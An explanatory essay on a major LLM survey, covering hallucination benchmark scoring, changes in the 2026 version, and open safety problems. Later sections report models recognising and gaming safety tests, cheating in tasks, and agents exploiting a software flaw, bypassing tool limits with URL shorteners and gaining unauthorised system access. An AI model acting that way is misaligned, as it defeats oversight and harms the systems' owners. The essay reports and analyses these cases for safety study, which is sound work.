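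The next table compares results from the HaluEval paper with the survey's scores. The average weights every sample equally, and the last two rows show the scores a model would get by always giving the same answer.

| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | User requests | Average | Score in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 79.44 | 66.64 | 66.64 |
| Claude 2 | 69.78 | 64.73 | 57.75 | 75.00 | 65.65 | 50.63 |
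| Llama 2-Chat (7B) | 49.60 | 43.99 | 49.55 | 20.46 | 43.82 | 43.82 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 6.68 | 17.55 | 20.63 | 9.54 | 14.18 | 44.16 |
| Always "no" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80.46 | 54 | |
| Always "yes" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 19.54 | 46 | |

For ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat and three other models, the average matches the survey's score to two decimal places. For Claude 2, the average is 15 points higher than the survey's score. Claude 2 scores 16 points below ChatGPT in the survey, but the two score almost the same in the original paper. Zhao and colleagues give no reason for the difference.

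The survey's lowest score is 14.18, for LLaMA (7B). Averaging the HaluEval paper's figures for Alpaca, a different model built on LLaMA, gives the same number, so one of the two tables probably has the wrong model name.

Whichever model it belongs to, 14 per cent is far below what a model would score by always answering "yes" or always answering "no". To score this low by judgement, a model would have to tell true from false quite well and then give the wrong answer nearly every time. Much more likely, the model often produced something other than "yes" or "no" and the scoring program counted this as wrong. Li and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they scored such replies. They suggest that models do badly because the false answers closely resemble the true ones, but this would push a score towards 50 per cent, not towards 7 or 14. The score therefore mostly measures whether the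 model could follow the answer format.

Some other small models probably scored low for a different reason. Llama 2-Chat's results are close to those of a program that always answers "yes", so it may have labelled almost everything a hallucination. Only four of the 15 models in the survey scored higher than a program that always answers "no", and all four are closed.

ChatGPT had some ability to recognise false text, but it was uneven. The paper reports 3,109 false answers and 3,868 false summaries that ChatGPT failed to recognise. If about half of each set of 10,000 items was false, it missed roughly six in ten of the false answers and nearly eight in ten of the false summaries. Most of the summaries it missed contained statements that were true but conflicted with the source document.

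Giving ChatGPT relevant facts from Wikipedia raised its accuracy at detecting errors from 63 to 77 per cent on questions, but only from 72 to 74 per cent on dialogue. Asking it to reason step by step helped a little with summaries and slightly hurt its results on questions and dialogue. The gains from Wikipedia facts support the survey's view that retrieval is a partial remedy, though they show that it helps the model detect errors, not avoid them.

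Other researchers kept using the benchmark. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests for LLMs, includes HaluEval's three generated sets and reports the percentage of items a model classifies correctly. It leaves out the user requests, which avoids the problem of the 80 per cent baseline.

### What changed in the 2026 journal version

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues classed human alignment as an "advanced" ability. In the journal article, they list it among the basic ones, next to language and reasoning. They keep TruthfulQA as a typical test of helpfulness and honesty, and CrowS-Pairs and RealToxicityPrompts as tests of harmlessness. They add IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and note a growing interest in bias and robustness. They no longer name WinoGender or HaluEval in the evaluation section.

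Zhao and colleagues also discuss the limits of testing at more length. They recommend removing test items from training data to prevent contamination, and updating benchmarks continually. They now warn that model judges can be biased by writing style, as well as by length and position. They describe "agent-as-a-judge" systems, which plan their assessments and use tools, as a way to improve the verdicts.

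A newer concern is the gap between test scores and practical use. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which models scored consistently under fixed test conditions but did much worse when the wording of the inputs varied. They want more realistic tests, such as simulated customer-service conversations, live coding sessions and web tasks with working interfaces.

The last concern is saturation, the point at which models score so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90 per cent. They doubt that new tests can keep pace, and ask how anyone would measure superintelligent abilities.

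These warnings apply to the alignment tests too, although Zhao and colleagues illustrate them mainly with capability tests. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so recent web pages may include its questions and correct answers. A model trained on those pages could look honest because it had memorised the answers. Zhao and colleagues recommend the test without mentioning this risk.

### Models that recognise a test

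The journal article does not list among its problems that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. By the end of 2026 this had become a serious difficulty for alignment testing. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. Unreliable tests make it more important to monitor models in use, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports, based on tests of models before release, that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

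A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. In the tests, the model met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its score substantially, and giving it an incorrect purpose lowered the score. A poor result may therefore mean that the model misunderstood the purpose of the test.

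A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the cheating rate of the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and used a single environment. The finding may also be compatible with the OpenAI result, because the added line reveals that the task is part of a benchmark and also hints at what the benchmark measures.

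Developers' own reports don't yet settle how much this matters. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous writer cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

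Some of the survey's alignment tests are more exposed to this problem than others. A perplexity comparison such as CrowS-Pairs measures the model's probabilities, so the model has no answer to choose. TruthfulQA is much more exposed because its questions are well known and their purpose is easy to guess. The realistic tasks that Zhao and colleagues call for in 2026 would be harder to recognise, but Hsu and Arnesen found their gap in tests of long, practical tasks, so realism alone may not be enough. OpenAI has begun to directly track the difference between test results and real use.

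## Which safety problems does the survey leave open, and how did the list change?

Every version of the survey ends with a list of problems for future research. The March 2023 version has six headings: theory and principle, model architecture, model training, model utilization, safety and alignment, and application and ecosystem. The 2026 journal article has nine, and safety has its own heading in both lists.

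### The list of March 2023

Zhao and colleagues began the safety item by saying that LLMs pose safety challenges similar to those of small language models. They gave hallucination as an example, in one sentence. They considered deliberate misuse worse, because someone can instruct a model to write harmful, biased or toxic text for a malicious system. For example, a fraudster might connect a model to hundreds of fake accounts.

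Zhao and colleagues referred readers to OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-3 and GPT-4 for privacy, overreliance, disinformation and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). That kept the item short but left these subjects to OpenAI's account of its own products.

The main remedy was RLHF, and much of the item is about making it practical. RLHF is hard to carry out properly because it needs good judgements from professional labellers. The survey called for a method that needs less human work without lowering the quality of the data, and suggested using LLMs to help with the labelling. This would cut the cost, but LLM judges tend to favour long answers and answers they generated themselves, and a reward model trained on their judgements can learn the same preferences.

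Zhao and colleagues also recommended including safety-related prompts in RLHF, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4. They described red teaming, in which testers write prompts designed to make a model misbehave and developers train the model to resist them. This training directly covers only attacks that testers thought of. They also proposed letting models learn from the feedback people give while chatting. This would provide a lot of cheap data, but users may reward a model for agreeing with them.

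Some safety concerns appeared under other headings. Under architecture, the team mentioned the "alignment tax", the loss of existing abilities when developers train a model to fit human values. Under applications, they wrote that safety should be a primary concern as people develop artificial general intelligence, but they did not explain what might go wrong.

### Warnings about medicine, law and finance

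Zhao and colleagues were more specific about harm when they discussed particular uses of LLMs. In March 2023 they warned that LLMs may fabricate medical misinformation, for instance by misinterpreting medical terms or giving advice that conflicts with medical guidelines. They also saw a privacy risk in uploading patients' health information. In education they noted concerns about cheating on homework, and in law they noted concerns about copyright, leaks of personal information and discrimination.

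By November 2023, Zhao and colleagues had added finance and scientific research to the list. Inaccurate or harmful output could damage financial markets, so they asked for stricter review and monitoring in finance. They also extended the warnings on education to include overreliance and unequal access for people who don't speak English. The same version covers models that take images as well as text. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-4V, sometimes drew baseless conclusions from a picture or produced harmful content about particular people or groups.

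These warnings show why a count of hallucinations is a poor measure of danger. A wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose are both factual errors, and a benchmark would normally count them equally. The team doesn't estimate how often any of these harms occur and, apart from the stricter review in finance, proposes few safeguards for particular fields.

### The arXiv list from November 2023

In November 2023 the team kept five of the six headings and changed the first to "basics and principles". They rewrote the safety item at about the same length, 260 words. It now began with "great safety challenges in practical use" and no longer compared LLMs with small models.

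Zhao and colleagues now also call hallucination a fundamental issue that comes from the probabilistic nature of LLMs. This is only partly right, because the theorem by Kalai and colleagues supports the claim for a model that has only been pre-trained, but not for a finished model that can decline to answer.

Zhao and colleagues made their complaint about RLHF more specific, saying that recruiting qualified annotators takes time and money. They added that RLHF training is difficult and unstable, and asked for simpler algorithms. Training is difficult partly because PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, needs an extra network called a value model. This network predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, and developers must update it alongside the LLM.

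The team now suggested federated learning to protect privacy. For example, several hospitals could each train a copy of a model on their own records without sharing them. They would send only the changes in the model's parameters to a central computer, which would combine the changes. This protection is only partial, because the finished model could still memorise part of a record and repeat it to a user.

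The team removed the proposals on safety-related prompts and on learning from chat, and dropped the alignment tax from the closing list. To address the problem of updating a model, they had asked in March for architectures that could take in new data without damaging what the model had already learned, but in November they asked for ways to correct particular outdated facts.

The wording of the safety item is unchanged in the 2026 arXiv update, which the survey's update log dates to 27 February. The log lists no changes to the closing section in between, so the autumn 2024 version almost certainly has the same text.

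Zhao and colleagues raise a newer safety problem in their section on reasoning models. They write that the unusual way these models work calls for specialised alignment strategies, but they don't describe any. The section also covers a training method that rewards correct solutions. It reduces the need for labellers by replacing the learned reward model with an automatic check against a known answer or a set of software tests. This works only for problems with definite answers. There is no answer key for whether a reply to a distressed user is safe, so training on such cases still depends on somebody's judgement.

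### The nine issues of 2026

The table matches the headings by subject, and some of the matches are approximate.

| March 2023 | arXiv text since November 2023 | 2026 journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and principle | Basics and principles | Theoretical foundations |
| Model architecture | Model architecture | Architecture innovations |
| Model training | Model training | Scaling enhancement; data barrier; training efficacy |
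| Model utilization | Model utilization | No separate item |
| Safety and alignment | Safety and alignment | Alignment and safety |
| Application and ecosystem | Application and ecosystem | Agentic AI; sustainability and responsibility |
| No separate item | No separate item | Capacity assessment |

The first five issues in the journal article are mostly about building stronger models at a lower cost. Zhao and colleagues want a theory of why predicting the next token produces general abilities, and architectures that handle very long texts efficiently. They also want to make scaling cheaper, cope with a shortage of good new text, and train models on fewer tokens than the trillions that leading models now require. Capacity assessment covers problems with benchmarks, which can be contaminated, unrealistic or saturated.

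Some of what the team says under these headings also matters for safety. Under training efficacy, they write that researchers lack reliable ways to steer training towards the results they want. Under theory, they say that research on models' inner workings has produced only fragmented, after-the-fact explanations. One of the main remedies they propose under safety is deeper insight into these inner workings, so it depends on a problem they list as unsolved.

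### Alignment and safety in the journal article

Zhao and colleagues now list the core risks as harmful or deceptive content, privacy breaches, and the amplification of threats to society. The item no longer mentions biased or toxic text, although the evaluation section notes growing attention to bias. "Deceptive" most naturally refers to content that misleads the public, and the item does not discuss whether a model might deceive its developers.

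The team groups hallucination with inconsistent answers and traces both to a general lack of robustness and to poor uncertainty quantification, which means that models are bad at estimating how likely they are to be wrong. This is more useful than the 2023 explanation that LLMs use knowledge "unconsciously", because it suggests what to fix. A model with good estimates of its own uncertainty could decline to answer or look something up, though good estimates would not be enough if training still rewarded guessing.

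The article no longer lists knowledge recency as an issue and mentions it only as a reason for using retrieval. A related weakness appears under architecture, where the team says the Transformer has trouble recalling facts.

Zhao and colleagues ask for more sophisticated alignment techniques, but their examples are red teaming and RLHF, which were both in the March 2023 list. They no longer mention simpler algorithms, federated learning or the cost of labellers. They now also want better benchmarks and detection tools to measure and monitor safety.

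The most important addition concerns human oversight. The team writes that these problems become especially urgent as AI systems approach superintelligence, because people may be unable to oversee and control such systems. They don't explain how this would happen, but it could happen in RLHF. Suppose raters have to choose between two programs of 50,000 lines each, and one has a security flaw that none of them can find. They will pick the program that looks better, and the reward model will learn to score programs by how they look. In 2023 the team worried that human feedback cost too much, but hiring more labellers would not solve this problem, because none of them could judge the work.

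How serious this is depends on how often checking an answer is easier than producing it. A computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found, so people can rely on the result without following every step. No such check exists for advice on how to run an economy, where mistakes may take years to show and people may still disagree about the cause.

### Misuse and the concentration of power

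In the arXiv text, the remedies for misuse are technical. In the journal article, Zhao and colleagues discuss misuse under sustainability and responsibility, alongside LLMs' energy use and carbon emissions. They call for governance frameworks to prevent misuse and to make LLMs serve the public interest, not only commercial incentives.

Adding governance makes sense, because alignment tuning protects against misuse only if the developer applies it and the user can't undo it. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues do not explain who should write the rules or how anyone would enforce them.

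Zhao and colleagues also want open and inclusive access to LLMs, and warn against a concentration of power that could stifle equity and innovation. Open access can conflict with preventing misuse. A developer who publishes a model's weights shares the technology widely, but can't take it back from people who misuse it. A company that keeps the weights private can block dangerous requests and suspend accounts, but this also concentrates more power in the company. Any governance framework would need a way to decide which models are safe to release openly, which the survey doesn't discuss.

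### A change of view or a shorter text?

The journal article is much shorter than the arXiv text, but its closing list is about the same length, at roughly 1,300 words in both November 2023 and 2026. The safety item shrank from about 260 words to 140, or from a fifth of the list to a tenth, partly because the list grew from six items to nine. Evaluation and governance have their own items, and some of their content concerns safety.

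Lack of space could explain why the team cut the details about labelling and federated learning, but not why they added material on human oversight and governance and a new explanation of hallucination. Their use of limited space for these subjects is good evidence that they had come to think them important.

The treatment of hallucination is harder to interpret. Hallucination never had more than a sentence in the closing lists, so little changed there. The evaluation section changed more. In 2026 Zhao and colleagues no longer treat knowledge utilization as a category of ability, and that category was where they used to discuss hallucination and knowledge recency. This was probably a side effect of reorganising the text. They still name hallucination as a safety problem, so they can't have thought it was solved.

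The 2026 arXiv update doesn't show whether the team still agrees with the old safety item. They posted the update while the journal was considering the article, and left the item in place. But the log's only entry for 2026 is an update to a figure showing new models, so they may not have reviewed the closing section.

### Agents and unauthorised action

An agent is an LLM-based system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser. In the journal article, Zhao and colleagues say that agents don't plan far enough ahead, recover poorly from errors and unexpected tool results, and struggle to manage memory over long tasks. They recommend dedicated components for memory, tracking the state of a task and checking that actions worked. They also want cheaper training. Their November 2023 list of remaining issues with agents was similar, covering efficiency,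 communication between agents and the abilities of the underlying models.

All of these might stop an agent from finishing a task. The item on agents does not mention that an agent can also finish a task by doing something it had no permission to do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases, from testing and the company's use of its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It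 gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems.

The URL-shortening case shows a problem with the survey's list. The tool had a limit, and Claude found another way to get the page. This counts as a good recovery if the agent is judged only on whether it finished its task. An agent that recovers better from errors could therefore break more rules, unless its training also teaches it which obstacles are errors and which are restrictions. The team's recommendation to verify actions would not help if the check covers only whether an action worked.

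More serious incidents came to light earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that released versions have, as is standard in such tests. These incidents are weaker evidence that Claude ignores limits, because it had been told the targets were not real. They do show that people can lose control of an agent through an ordinary mistake in test setup.

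The survey's team could not have known about these incidents, because the journal accepted their article in March 2026 and Anthropic published its first report on the incidents on 30 July. One of the four took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Still, the general risk was foreseeable, since the team was already describing agents that browse the web and operate computers. In the safety item, the team also asks for better "controllability", which could cover unauthorised action.

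Anthropic's search for further incidents supports the team's call for better monitoring tools. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident because it left out some tests that had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. Models can therefore do more work than people can oversee well before the models are superintelligent.
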